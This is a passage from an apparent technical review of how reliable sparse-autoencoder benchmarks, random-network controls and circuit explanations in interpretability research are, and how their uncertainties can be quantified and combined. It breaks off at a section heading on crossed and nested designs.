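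The study also provides little evidence about architecture in general. For each model, it covers three designs at a single layer, with one trained SAE per design, so it can't separate the effect of the design from that of the training seed. The Apertus SAEs also differ in training length, and the Matryoshka one has a smaller dictionary. The Pythia SAEs come from the public benchmark SAEBench.

The scorer stayed the same throughout, so the shares don't include its contribution. Other studies suggest that this contribution isn't negligible. Paulo and colleagues found that smaller scorers give lower scores, and that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gives higher simulation scores than Llama 3.1 70B, although the two gave similar distributions for detection and fuzzing. In *From Input to Output* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol regraded explanations for 250 features that DeepSeek-V4-Pro had already graded, using the same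 evidence and rules. These grades differ from the four scores above because they concern a feature's effect on the model's output and the feature's overall function. The two models made the same pass-or-fail judgment in 87.1% of cases for output and 80.4% for function.

Using more passages, draws and scorers would make a score more repeatable but not more valid. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) often found similar scores for trained and randomly initialised Pythia models across a wide range of sizes. Gerasimov's team had already seen this problem with a single randomly initialised GPT-2.

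## How can a bias be detected when the true features are unknown?

Repeating the scoring can't reveal an error that is the same every time, such as a scoring model's tendency to overrate features that respond to a single word. A laboratory looks for such errors with a reference material, a sample whose value it already knows from a better method. It measures the sample in the usual way and takes the difference from the known value as an estimate of the bias. No such sample exists for the features of a real language model, because nobody has a better method of identifying them.

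Researchers test the method on cases where they know what it should find. Some generate artificial activations from features they chose themselves. Others compile a program into a network, as in the X-Proportion model, so they know its mechanism in advance. Researchers can also run a method where it should find nothing, much as a chemist analyses a blank sample of pure water.

### Six scores for the quality of an SAE

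Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, used several such checks on SAEBench, the standard suite of benchmarks for comparing SAEs. The audit covers six scores:

- Sparse probing trains a simple classifier to recognise a concept, such as a person's profession, from the $k$ most informative features. The score is the classifier's accuracy, averaged over five datasets.
- The sae-probes score comes from the same kind of test with 113 datasets and a more carefully tuned classifier.
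- Autointerp is an autointerpretability score averaged over 1,000 random features.
- RAVEL uses features to change one fact in the model's output, such as the country Paris is in. It averages a score for changing that fact ("cause") and a score for leaving other facts alone ("isolation").
- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts from a classifier that confuses two attributes, such as profession and gender. It switches off the $N$ features most associated with the unwanted attribute and measures how much of the confusion disappears.
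- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) switches off the $N$ features that matter most to a classifier for one profession, and measures how much more this harms that classifier than the classifiers for other professions.

### How far apart must two scores be?

Chanin scored one Gemma Scope SAE (about 65,000 features) five times on each benchmark. Only the benchmark's random seed changed between runs, so all the scatter comes from the scoring.

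| Score | Mean | Standard deviation | Minimum reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, $k=1$ | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| sae-probes, $k=5$ | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Sparse probing, $k=1$ | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| Sparse probing, $k=5$ | 0.852 | 0.003 | 0.012 |
| Autointerp | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| RAVEL, average | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL, cause only | 0.676 | 0.019 | 0.075 |
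| SCR, $N=10$ | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| SCR, $N=500$ | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
| TPP, $N=50$ | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |
| TPP, $N=500$ | 0.345 | 0.010 | 0.039 |

The last column is for somebody who scores two SAEs once each and wants to know whether the gap between them exceeds the noise. If a single score has standard deviation $\sigma$, the difference between two independent scores has standard deviation $\sigma\sqrt 2$. Chanin had only an estimate $s$ of $\sigma$, based on five runs, so the 95% limit comes from the $t$ distribution with four degrees of freedom. That limit is 2.776, where a normal distribution would give 1.96:

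$$|\Delta|_{\min} = t \cdot s\sqrt 2 = 2.776 \times 1.414\,s \approx 3.93\,s.$$

Two SAEs whose sae-probes scores at $k=5$ differ by 0.005 are therefore indistinguishable on this evidence.

Averaging over $S$ runs of each SAE lowers the threshold to $t\,s\sqrt{2/S}$, where $t$ has $2S-2$ degrees of freedom. This is about $2.27s$ for three runs and $1.46s$ for five. Chanin's values of $1.6s$ and $1.0s$ leave out the factor $\sqrt 2$, so a reader who uses them will accept too many differences as real.

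RAVEL shows how much a correlation between errors can matter. Its cause and isolation scores have standard deviations of 0.019 and 0.018. If their errors were independent, their average would have a standard deviation of 0.013. It is actually 0.001, so a run that scores high on one must score low on the other by almost the same amount.

Chanin repeated the exercise on three more SAEs and reports that the noise differs by up to about a factor of two between them, but some of the detailed results show larger gaps. For SCR at $N=500$, the standard deviation is 0.007 on an SAE for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.060 on one for GPT-2 small. Five runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, but the error in that estimate is too small to explain a gap this large. Authors should therefore work out the threshold for the SAE they are using.

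### Telling similar SAEs apart

Rescoring one SAE leaves out the effect of retraining it. To include this effect, Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE that differ only in how many nested dictionary sizes each training step samples. Each variant had three training seeds, and nine checkpoints from every run give 108 values of each score. Chanin split their variance into three parts: the variance between the variants' means, the variance between seeds of the same variant, and the variance between checkpoints of the same run. The share that belongs to the variants is the signal a researcher wants:

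$$\text{share} = \frac{V_{\text{variant}}}{V_{\text{variant}} + V_{\text{seed}} + V_{\text{checkpoint}}}.$$

| Score | Variant | Training seed | Checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 39% | 0% | 61% |
| sae-probes, $k=1$ | 27% | 8% | 65% |
| RAVEL, average | 25% | 26% | 49% |
| Autointerp | 16% | 11% | 72% |
| TPP, $N=10$ | 10% | 13% | 77% |
| SCR, $N=10$ | 9% | 45% | 46% |
| Sparse probing, $k=1$ | 5% | 71% | 24% |

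In simulations with pure noise, the variants' share exceeded 20% less than once in a thousand trials, and Chanin used 20% as the threshold for a clear signal. Only seven of 34 scores exceeded that threshold. Three of them (squared error, explained variance and the cosine similarity of the reconstruction) measure nearly the same thing, and a fourth is the fraction of features that are ever active. The other three are sae-probes at $k=1$ and $k=5$ and the RAVEL average.

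The RAVEL result is doubtful. The simulation treated all 108 values as independent, but the nine checkpoints of one run share a seed. A stricter test compares the variation between variants with the variation between seeds alone. If the variants don't differ, $3V_{\text{variant}}/V_{\text{seed}}$ should be around 1 and exceed 4.07 only 5% of the time. The published shares give about 10 and 8 for the two sae-probes scores but only 2.9 for RAVEL.

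For nine of the 34 scores, including SCR and TPP at the usual $N=10$, a different variant scored best under each of the three seeds. If the best variant were chosen at random for each seed, the same would happen for about 13 of the 34. Chanin therefore uses the count as an illustration and bases the argument on the variance shares.

### Scores against known features

None of this shows whether a score measures the right thing. For that, Chanin turned to SynthSAEBench, a synthetic benchmark built with Adrià Garriga-Alonso, which generates activations from 16,384 known directions $\mathbf{d}_i$:

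$$\mathbf{x} = \mathbf{b} + \sum_{i=1}^{16{,}384} c_i\,\mathbf{d}_i.$$

The strengths $c_i$ are zero for most features in any one example. To imitate language, 10,880 of the features form 128 trees, in which a feature can be active only when its parent is. For example, "poodle" could be active only when "dog" is. Some features are also far more common than others.

Chanin trained 35 SAEs on these activations, covering five designs at seven levels of sparsity. Each SAE has 4,096 entries, so it should learn roughly the 4,096 most common features. Because the true features are known, each SAE's quality can be measured directly in two ways. The first is the average cosine similarity between the SAE's directions and the true directions they match. The second is an F1 score for how well the examples that activate the SAE's features match those that activate the true ones. The table gives rank correlations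 between the benchmark scores and these two measures across the 35 SAEs. A value of 1 means the benchmark ranks the SAEs in the same order as the direct measure, and −1 means it reverses that order.

| Score | Correlation with true directions | Correlation with true activity |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, $k=1$ | 0.70 | 0.31 |
| Sparse probing, $k=16$ | 0.49 | −0.22 |
| SCR, $N=10$ | 0.65 | 0.41 |
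| SCR, $N=500$ | −0.64 | −0.42 |
| TPP, $N=10$ | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| TPP, $N=500$ | 0.60 | −0.49 |
| TPP, $N=500$, on features too rare for the SAE | 0.71 | 0.25 |

TPP fails at its usual setting, but it tracks the quality of the directions more closely when the test uses rare features that the SAE has probably not learned. SCR does well at $N=10$ but ranks SAEs in reverse order at $N=500$. Even at $N=10$, it scores a perfect SAE, built from the true features, below 11 of the 35 trained ones. Chanin advises against using either metric.

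Sparse probing passes, partly because Chanin counts a score as valid if it correlates with either measure of the truth. At $k=16$ it correlates positively with one and weakly negatively with the other. Nearly every SAE scores above 0.99 at that setting, which leaves little room to rank them, even though their average cosines range from 0.56 to 0.79. Autointerp and RAVEL require real text, so synthetic activations can't test them.

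### Repeatable and wrong

SCR at $N=500$ is fairly repeatable, with scatter of about 6% of its value on the Gemma Scope SAE, but it ranks better SAEs lower on synthetic data. Any fixed function of an SAE's weights would be perfectly repeatable, even if it were unrelated to quality.

Nobody knows the true features of Gemma 2 2B, but researchers can still test a score by damaging an SAE on purpose and checking whether the score drops. Chanin shuffled the decoder vectors of a Gemma Scope SAE, so that each feature was still active on the same text but added the wrong direction to the reconstruction. A second control had random weights and a threshold that kept the average number of active features the same.

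| SAE | Sparse probing, $k=5$ | sae-probes, $k=5$ | Autointerp | RAVEL, average | SCR, $N=10$ | TPP, $N=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.858 | 0.881 | 0.790 | 0.697 | 0.208 | 0.046 |
| Shuffled decoder | 0.857 | 0.881 | 0.790 | 0.290 | −0.002 | 0.004 |
| Random weights | 0.744 | 0.745 | 0.694 | 0.291 | −0.002 | 0.002 |

The first three scores don't change when the decoder becomes useless, because they use only the encoder. They can measure the encoder well, and are misleading only when quoted as the quality of the whole SAE. RAVEL and SCR drop clearly. Chanin says TPP does too, but its score with the decoder intact has a standard deviation of 0.029 over three runs, so that drop could be noise.

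An author can also check whether a score ranks SAEs in the order it should, such as higher after more training. Chanin tracked four quite different SAEs through 1.5 billion tokens of training. Reconstruction error improved in all four, but SCR and TPP at $N=500$ fell, as though training had made the SAEs worse.

### Looking where there should be nothing to find

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond, because it tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports a similar experiment on a version of BERT, an early language model, with all its weights randomised. The experiment ran 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews through the network and correlated the main directions of variation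 in each layer's activations with whether the review was positive. Some correlations had $p$-values below 0.05, as about one in twenty would by chance. A simple classifier trained on the activations also predicted the sentiment with some success.

The usual correction for multiple tests should remove the correlations, but it can't remove the classifier's success. That success is probably genuine, because a random network still passes on information about which words a sentence contains, and words such as "terrible" indicate the sentiment. It doesn't show that the network computes sentiment. The paper therefore recommends comparing a result with the same analysis of a randomised network instead of with chance. For classifiers like this one, the comparison removed some false discoveries and made the remaining effects much smaller. Instead of randomising every weight, researchers can reinitialise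 a single block or use a partly trained checkpoint, and each control tests something different.

Heap and colleagues examined what a randomised network retains by training SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used each model in its trained form and in three randomised forms: the weights from before training, weights redrawn with the same mean and variance, and weights redrawn everywhere except in the token embeddings. In a further control, they kept the trained weights but replaced each token's embedding with new random noise every time the token occurred. Llama 3.1 70B explained and scored 100 features from each SAE. In the largest model, fuzzing scores for the randomised forms overlapped with those for the trained form, while scores for the noise control were near chance. The gap between trained and randomised forms was wider in small models.

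A randomised network has a consistent signal for each word, which the noise control lacks. An SAE can therefore find a feature in the randomised network that is active on "papers", and the explanation "the word 'papers'" is correct. This makes a randomised network an imperfect blank. It shows how high a score can get from word identity alone.

Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity spreads over different tokens, to look for a difference that the scores don't show. Features spread over more tokens in the later layers of trained models, but stayed tied to one or a few tokens in every layer of randomised ones. Only the trained models had features that were active on many different tokens and still fitted their explanations well. Heap and colleagues conclude only that average scores can't establish that SAEs learn something from training, not that SAEs learn nothing from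 it.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained model and randomized parts of the SAE. They trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B with either the encoder or the decoder frozen at random values, and a "soft-frozen" version whose decoder vectors had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting values. These baselines scored close to fully trained SAEs on autointerpretability (0.87 against 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and RAVEL (0.73 against 0.72).

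The soft-frozen version usually came closest to the ordinary SAE. It is less random than it sounds, because a unit vector with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a component of 0.6 in any perpendicular direction, and the encoder is free to learn. The RAVEL score fell to about 0.6 with the decoder fully frozen, and below 0.3 in Chanin's control, where all the weights are random. So the benchmarks can detect an SAE that has learned nothing, but they barely separate an ordinary SAE from one whose directions stay near random values.

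### From a failed check to a line in the budget

Where a control gives a stable number, an author can subtract it, as the GUM recommends for any recognised systematic effect. In Chanin's test, sparse probing gave 0.858 for the intact SAE and 0.744 for the random one, with standard deviations of 0.004 and 0.008 over three runs each. The corrected score and its standard uncertainty are

$$0.858 - 0.744 = 0.114, \qquad u = \sqrt{\frac{0.004^2 + 0.008^2}{3}} \approx 0.005.$$

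The result is now the accuracy this one SAE gains over a random SAE of the same sparsity, and it has to be reported that way.

The checks often only put limits on a bias. In a synthetic experiment by Korznikov and colleagues, 3,200 known features varied widely in frequency, and four SAE designs all explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the true features, while the other three recovered 7–9%, so explained variance is a poor indicator of recovery. If an author knows only that an SAE explained 71% of the variance, and has no reason to favour any recovery rate between 7% and 43%, a rectangular distribution over that range gives an estimate of 25% and a Type B standard uncertainty of $18/\sqrt 3 \approx 10$ percentage points. The range is much narrower if the author knows that the SAE is not TopK.

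Neither approach can fix a score that ranks SAEs in the wrong order. A rank correlation of −0.64 can't be used to work out how much to add or subtract, so the remedy is to stop using the score.

### Does a bias on synthetic data carry over to a real model?

The 25 ± 10% applies to a real SAE only if recovery works there as it does on the artificial data. Laboratory medicine calls this condition "commutability", meaning that measuring procedures behave on a reference material as they do on patients' samples.

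The best argument for applying results from synthetic data to real models is that a design that fails on easy data should also fail on harder data. Korznikov and colleagues gave their SAEs the right dictionary size and sparsity, which nobody knows for a real model, and made the features independent of each other. They argue that more realistic data would only be harder, since three of the four designs failed even then. This is plausible, but their own results don't quite fit it. When all features were equally common, BatchTopK recovered three of the 3,200 features and TopK recovered 99.9%. With more realistic frequencies, BatchTopK improved to between 7% and 9%, while TopK fell to 43%. Changing the feature frequencies therefore changed the size of the bias, in opposite directions for the two designs, and researchers would have to guess those frequencies for a real model.

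The structure a designer builds into artificial data can also determine which failure appears. Gerasimov and colleagues got seed-dependent features from their artificial data because they had built in true features that share a low-dimensional subspace.

Chanin tested three altered versions of SynthSAEBench. The rank correlation between SCR at $N=10$ and the quality of the directions was 0.90 with more variable feature strengths, 0.30 with features half as frequent, and −0.10 with features 1.5 times as frequent. Chanin considers this variation too large to be explained by noise in the choice of tasks. But each version had only five trained SAEs, and a rank correlation between five unrelated pairs of values has a standard deviation of 0.5. The correlations for sparse probing varied just as much, at 0.90, 0.00 and 1.00, and Chanin attributes the zero to a peculiarity of that dataset. Five SAEs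 are too few to tell whether the variation in either score's correlations is due to chance.

Part of commutability can be tested without knowing any true features, by checking whether a score behaves consistently on synthetic and real data. SCR at $N=500$ is consistent, since it gives lower scores to better synthetic SAEs and also falls as real SAEs train. TPP is inconsistent. On real SAEs it rises with training at $N=10$ and falls at $N=500$, but on synthetic ones its correlation with the true directions is near zero at $N=10$ and positive at $N=500$. The comparison is loose, since training longer isn't the same as changing the design, but it gives a reason to trust the synthetic results for SCR at large $N$ more than those for TPP.

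A budget can state the remaining doubt as a separate term. If $S$ is the score, $B$ the bias measured on synthetic data and $T$ the unknown difference between that bias and the real one, then

$$Q = S - B - T, \qquad u^2(Q) = u^2(S) + u^2(B) + u^2(T),$$

with $T$ estimated as zero and the three terms independent. Suppose, as an invented example, that a score is too high by 0.10, 0.14 and 0.21 on three synthetic datasets. The mean bias is 0.15, and the standard deviation between datasets is 0.056. For one further dataset of the same kind, $B$ and $T$ together have a standard uncertainty of $0.056\sqrt{1+1/3} \approx 0.064$. With only two degrees of freedom the coverage factor is 4.30, so the 95% interval for the bias is 0.15 ± 0.28, which includes zero.

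More datasets would narrow the interval, provided the real model resembles another draw from the same family. But all the synthetic data described here are sums of a few fixed directions. If a real model stores some of its information differently, adding more of these datasets would not reveal the resulting bias.

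## What happens when several explanations fit equally well?

Measuring a bias assumes there is one right answer to compare with, but several explanations of how a network works may be equally right.

Two analyses of the same model can disagree because each used a limited sample of prompts, in which case they will agree once they use more prompts. They can also disagree because the question was incomplete, as when one team uses zero ablation and another uses resample ablation. Stating the question fully resolves that disagreement. But sometimes incompatible explanations pass every test even though the question is complete and the data are unlimited. Statisticians call a quantity non-identifiable if no amount of the available kind of data could determine it.

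### One small network, 85 circuits

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for this problem in networks small enough for a computer to check every candidate explanation. They trained multilayer perceptrons on Boolean functions, whose inputs and outputs are all 0 or 1. Their main example is XOR (exclusive or), which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network computes XOR perfectly with two hidden layers of three neurons each. It has 18 connections, so there are only $2^{18} = 262{,}144$ subsets of connections to check.

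An explanation in this setting consists of an algorithm and its location in the network. Researchers can look for either one first.

When the team looked for the location first, they went through the sub-networks and kept those that compute XOR on their own. They found 85 circuits with zero error. They then searched each circuit for interpretations. An interpretation assigns a logic gate, such as AND or OR, to each neuron, along with a rule $\tau$ that translates the neuron's activations into 0s and 1s. It is valid if translating first and then applying the gate gives the same result as running the network first and then translating:

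$$A_j\big(\tau(\mathbf{h})\big) = \tau_j\big(g_j(\mathbf{h})\big).$$

Here $\mathbf{h}$ contains the activations that feed into neuron $j$, $g_j$ is what the network computes from them, and $A_j$ is the gate. Each circuit had about 536 valid interpretations on average, for a total of roughly 45,500 pairs of circuit and interpretation.

Starting from the algorithm, the researchers looked for groups of neurons that could correspond to its intermediate steps. For example, XOR can be computed as "at least one input is 1, but not both", or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". To test a match, researchers give an intermediate step the value it would have on a different input, do the same to the matching neurons, and compare the two outputs. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of cases in which the outputs agree. Only two candidate algorithms were tested,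 and both reached a perfect score in the same network. The search found 159 mappings, and each algorithm fitted more than one set of neurons.

Some of these explanations may differ only slightly. A neuron that computes OR also computes NOR if the meanings of 0 and 1 are swapped, and one circuit may contain another plus a harmless extra connection. But such small differences can't account for two different algorithms that both score perfectly. According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, the number of valid explanations in these experiments grows dramatically as the networks get larger.

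### Why more data does not narrow the choice

XOR has four possible inputs, and the team could test all of them. There is no sampling error left to reduce.

A hand-built network shows how two explanations can both fit complete data. It has two hidden neurons, $h_1$ and $h_2$, and an output above 0.5 counts as 1.

| Inputs | $h_1$ (sum of the inputs) | $h_2$ (1 if both inputs are 1) | Output, $h_1 - 2h_2$ |
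|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

One analyst reads $h_1$ as "at least one input is 1", which is true when the activation is 1 or 2. Another reads it as "exactly one input is 1", which is true only when the activation is 1. Both analysts describe the output as "$h_1$ is true and $h_2$ is false", and both explanations are correct on all four inputs. The analysts disagree about whether $h_1$ alone already gives the answer.

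Bayes' rule shows why repeating the test wouldn't help. If explanations $E_1$ and $E_2$ give the data $D$ the same probability, then

$$\frac{P(E_1 \mid D)}{P(E_2 \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid E_1)}{P(D \mid E_2)} \times \frac{P(E_1)}{P(E_2)} = \frac{P(E_1)}{P(E_2)}.$$

When two explanations fit the data equally well, no amount of that data changes the odds between them. Any probabilities an author assigns to them come from prior judgement, such as a preference for simple algorithms.

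A different kind of test can help here, as with the neuron that could mean "doctor" or "male". Suppose we run the network on the inputs 0 and 1 but set $h_1$ to 2, its value when both inputs are 1. The output becomes 2, which counts as 1. This matches the "at least one" reading but not the "exactly one" reading, so the intervention rules out the second. In the trained XOR network, though, the two algorithms had already passed the intervention test.

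Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, searched for the indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small under 15,840 combinations of settings, of which 7,561 produced a circuit. Fixed code then classified each circuit by the layers that dominate it, which were early layers in 47.9% of cases, late layers in 43.6% and middle layers in 8.5%. Reporting an average layer with an error bar would misdescribe these results, because it would suggest that the middle layers are a plausible answer when the fewest analyses gave it.

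### Is the same true of language models?

Nobody can check every subset of the 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small, so the evidence for larger models is less direct.

Mahale's results mix all three kinds of disagreement. The settings include different prompts, which cause scatter, and different ablations and metrics, which can change the question. Many of the circuits also don't fit well. About a third have only ten edges, and accuracy rises from 51% to 95% as circuits get larger, so the smallest ones do little better than guessing between the two names. The 7,561 answers therefore overstate the number of good explanations.

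Bayat Makou and colleagues have better evidence that different circuits can do a task equally well. Their circuits for the copying task were 99.0–101.7% as accurate on prompts from a different draw of the same frequency band as on the draw used to find them. But in the largest model, only 21–27% of edges appeared in the circuits from all three draws. They conclude that the search samples from a class of interchangeable circuits.

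Equal accuracy doesn't establish that two circuits work the same way, and Mahale disputes this conclusion using Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is how often two circuits are both right or both wrong on the same example, and $p_e$ is how often that would happen if their errors were unrelated. Mahale's circuits agreed on 60.3% of examples, but $\kappa$ was only 0.015. Kappa stayed below 0.05 even for large, accurate circuits. However, the random seed in this study selects the prompts, and Mahale doesn't say whether the compared results come from the same prompts. If they don't, kappa would be near zero for any circuits.

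The same correction weakens one part of the case for interchangeable circuits. In models above 70 million parameters, Bayat Makou's circuits agreed on 78–93% of examples. Their average accuracies were 88–96%, so they would agree on about 79–92% of examples even if their errors were unrelated, and high accuracy alone explains the agreement. Stronger evidence comes from swapping activations at the final position between prompts from different frequency bands. The model's answer followed the swapped-in activation at least 94% of the time. This suggests that the model represents the answer in the same form for rare and common words, but it doesn't show that the model computes the answer in the same way.

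Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, searched exhaustively in real language models by restricting each search to 12 neurons. The questions have two steps. For example, to answer a question about a character in *The Lion King*, the model has to identify the main character, Simba, on the way to the right answer, Scar. Copying the activations of 12 chosen neurons from a run on the first step alone made the model prefer "Simba". Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons for each question, in three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. All 12 neurons together changed the answer in 28 of 32 cases. In 17 of those, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change it.

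These subsets may not be rival explanations. A subset's effect was close to a scaled sum of its neurons' separate effects ($R^2$ of 0.84 to 0.90). If effects add up and the whole group has more than twice the effect needed, it can often be split into two groups that are each sufficient. "All 12 neurons contribute" then describes both results. This would also explain why separate sufficient subsets were more common when the model only slightly preferred the right answer (13 of 15 cases, against 4 of 13). Yavuz treats that comparison as exploratory because the cut-off was chosen after seeing results from one model.

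### What can be reported instead

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, define an equivalence class as a set of hypotheses that nobody can tell apart with the tests available. A quantity is identifiable if it is the same for every member of the class. In symbols, if $\mathcal{E}$ is the set of explanations that pass all the tests and $q(E)$ is what explanation $E$ implies about some question, then the evidence answers the question when

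$$q(E) = q(E') \quad \text{for all } E, E' \in \mathcal{E}.$$

An author can therefore make a definite claim about $q$ without knowing which explanation is right. In the hand-built network, $h_2$ detects two 1s under both readings, so that claim was safe before the intervention. If $q$ is a number that differs between explanations, the author can report its lowest and highest values over $\mathcal{E}$. This range has no confidence level and doesn't shrink with more data of the same kind.

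For a small network, an author can list $\mathcal{E}$ in full. For a large one, the author can publish the circuits found in repeated searches, but this list will be incomplete, and a range computed from it may be too narrow.

Reporting only what all the circuits share can mislead, because the shared part may not work on its own. Suppose a task needs component $a$ and either $b$ or $c$. The circuits $\{a,b\}$ and $\{a,c\}$ both work, but their intersection, $\{a\}$, doesn't. Bayat Makou and colleagues similarly found that the edges common to all five of their conditions recovered only 14–71% of the full circuits' accuracy, with the lowest figure in the largest model. Adding the edges found in three or four of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the gap in models above 70 million parameters. Authors who report a shared core should therefore test it as a circuit by itself.

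A coarser claim can also remove the ambiguity. If the individual SAE features in a subspace change with the seed, an author might claim only that the model uses that subspace. An author might also claim that a circuit copies a token from earlier in the prompt, without specifying its edges. This only works if the admissible explanations agree at the coarser level. In Mahale's study, statements that named only early, middle or late layers still differed in 27% of pairs of circuits of equal size. They agreed completely for circuits of 5,000 edges or more, but circuits that large narrow down the mechanism very little.

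### Does an explanation have to be unique?

Méloux and colleagues describe a pragmatic position on which an explanation only has to predict a model's behaviour or let people change it. The best argument for this position is that both can be tested directly. An engineer who wants to remove a bias from a translation model can try an edit, measure the bias, and check that nothing else got worse. If two explanations lead to the same successful edit, knowing which is correct wouldn't change what the engineer does. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) adds that searching for a network's "true" features assumes there is one natural way to divide it up. The paper favours explanatory pluralism, which accepts several overlapping models of one system for different purposes.

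Pluralism doesn't fully explain the XOR results. The team fixed the behaviour and the kind of explanation in advance, so the rival algorithms can't come from differences in purpose.

People who want a single account usually think of an explanation as a description of real events. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) requires an explanation to give a continuous causal chain from input to output. If two such chains are incompatible, someone who can't choose between them doesn't yet know how the network produced its output. The practical argument for a single account seems stronger. People want explanations so that they can predict untested cases, and two accounts that fit every past test may lead to different predictions for the next one. Joshi and colleagues give the example of an intervention that makes a model refuse harmful requests on the tested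 prompts. This result doesn't establish that researchers have found *the* refusal mechanism, or that the intervention will work on a new jailbreak.

This argument should worry a pragmatist too, since an explanation that fails on new inputs is a poor tool. But it only applies to explanations that make different predictions somewhere, and a new test could in principle distinguish those. If two explanations make the same predictions for every possible input and intervention, the remaining reason to want just one is that it feels more like understanding. Méloux and colleagues connect that feeling to a human preference for coherent stories, which isn't evidence about the network. Whether uniqueness matters therefore depends on how the explanation will be used, so an author has to check whether the surviving explanations differ on anything the reader will rely on.

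### Stating the assumptions behind a causal claim

An author can also shorten the list of explanations by assuming, for instance, that ablating a circuit doesn't activate a dormant parallel route, or that an SAE recovers the model's own features and not some other basis. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) argues that any paper making a causal claim should state assumptions like these. The XOR network illustrates the paper's slogan, "Validation is not identification", since all 85 circuits have a perfect validation score.

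One proposal sets five requirements, modelled on the practice of economists who estimate causal effects. Authors should say in the abstract whether the claim is causal and name the strategy that identifies it. The main text should list the assumptions in a numbered section, with reasons for believing them. For each core assumption, authors should provide a test, a sensitivity analysis or a finding that would count against it. They should also explain how the conclusions would change if an assumption failed.

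To show the need for this, Lin and Liu audited ten well-known papers on circuits, sparse autoencoders, causal abstraction and probing. One person coded each paper on four questions.

| Question | Results for the ten papers |
|---|---|
| Is there a causal claim in the abstract? | 2 explicit, with no identification strategy named; 8 implicit |
| Does the main text state the assumptions? | 0 in a dedicated section; 6 in part; 4 not at all |
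| Does the paper test an assumption? | 0 with a test that could refute it; 3 with a sensitivity analysis only; 7 with neither |
| Does a validation score take the place of identification? | 5 yes; 3 partly; 2 no |

The two papers that kept validation and identification apart were both written to show how validation can fail.

Lin and Liu chose the ten papers deliberately and say that the counts don't estimate how common the practice is. They also had two people code 30 papers, none of which received credit for a dedicated section. That result adds little, because the coders saw only abstracts and basic details such as the venue, which can't show whether the main text contains such a section. The coders agreed poorly on how far assumptions were disclosed ($\kappa = 0.26$). Between 19 and 26 of the 30 papers used a validation score in place of identification, depending on how the coders' disagreements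 were resolved.

The audit is also a little hard on the indirect object paper. Lin and Liu write that Wang and colleagues never engaged with the possibility of parallel pathways, but Wang's team tested the circuit for completeness and found backup heads that take over when the main ones are ablated. A missing section doesn't mean the researchers ignored the problem. The example still favours disclosure, because a numbered list of assumptions would have made it easier to see which ones the tests supported.

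Lin and Liu expect some researchers to object that interpretability is engineering, not causal science. They answer that these researchers can avoid the requirement by describing their results without causal language. They also accept that the sections could turn into boilerplate, and suggest that reviewers look for assumptions that some finding could contradict. "The circuit is complete" would pass that check if the authors also said how much performance would have to remain after ablating the circuit for them to give up the claim.

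## How can the separate uncertainties be combined?

A list of assumptions covers the uncertainties that more data can't resolve. Researchers have measured many of the others, but usually one at a time, with seeds studied in one paper, prompts in another, and ablations in a third. A single result is subject to all of these uncertainties at once, and combining them requires a model of how each source affects the score.

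### A model for one score

Suppose a team scores a circuit or a feature using seed $i$, prompt sample $j$ and method $k$. A random-effects model splits the score into a mean and a series of shifts:

$$y_{ijk} = \mu + S_i + P_j + M_k + (SP)_{ij} + (SM)_{ik} + (PM)_{jk} + \varepsilon_{ijk}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean over all the seeds, prompt samples and methods that the claim covers. $S_i$ is the shift due to the seed, $P_j$ the shift due to the prompts and $M_k$ the shift due to the method. The residual $\varepsilon_{ijk}$ is everything else, such as randomness in a language model used for scoring.

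The three terms in brackets are interactions, which are shifts specific to a particular combination. In an invented example, mean ablation scores 80% on one set of prompts and 90% on another, while resample ablation scores 90% and 80%. Both methods average 85% and so do both sets, so neither factor has an effect of its own. But a team that compared the methods on only one set would find a 10-point gap, and which method scored higher would depend on the set.

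"Random effects" means that the model treats the seeds in the study as draws from a larger population of seeds, and likewise for the other factors. Each term then has a variance, called a variance component. If the effects are independent, the variance of one score is the sum of the components. For an average over $a$ seeds, $b$ prompt samples and $c$ methods in every combination, it is

$$u^2 = \frac{\sigma_S^2}{a} + \frac{\sigma_P^2}{b} + \frac{\sigma_M^2}{c} + \frac{\sigma_{SP}^2}{ab} + \frac{\sigma_{SM}^2}{ac} + \frac{\sigma_{PM}^2}{bc} + \frac{\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{abc}.$$

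The seed component $\sigma_S^2$ shrinks only when the team trains with more seeds.

### Crossed and nested designs

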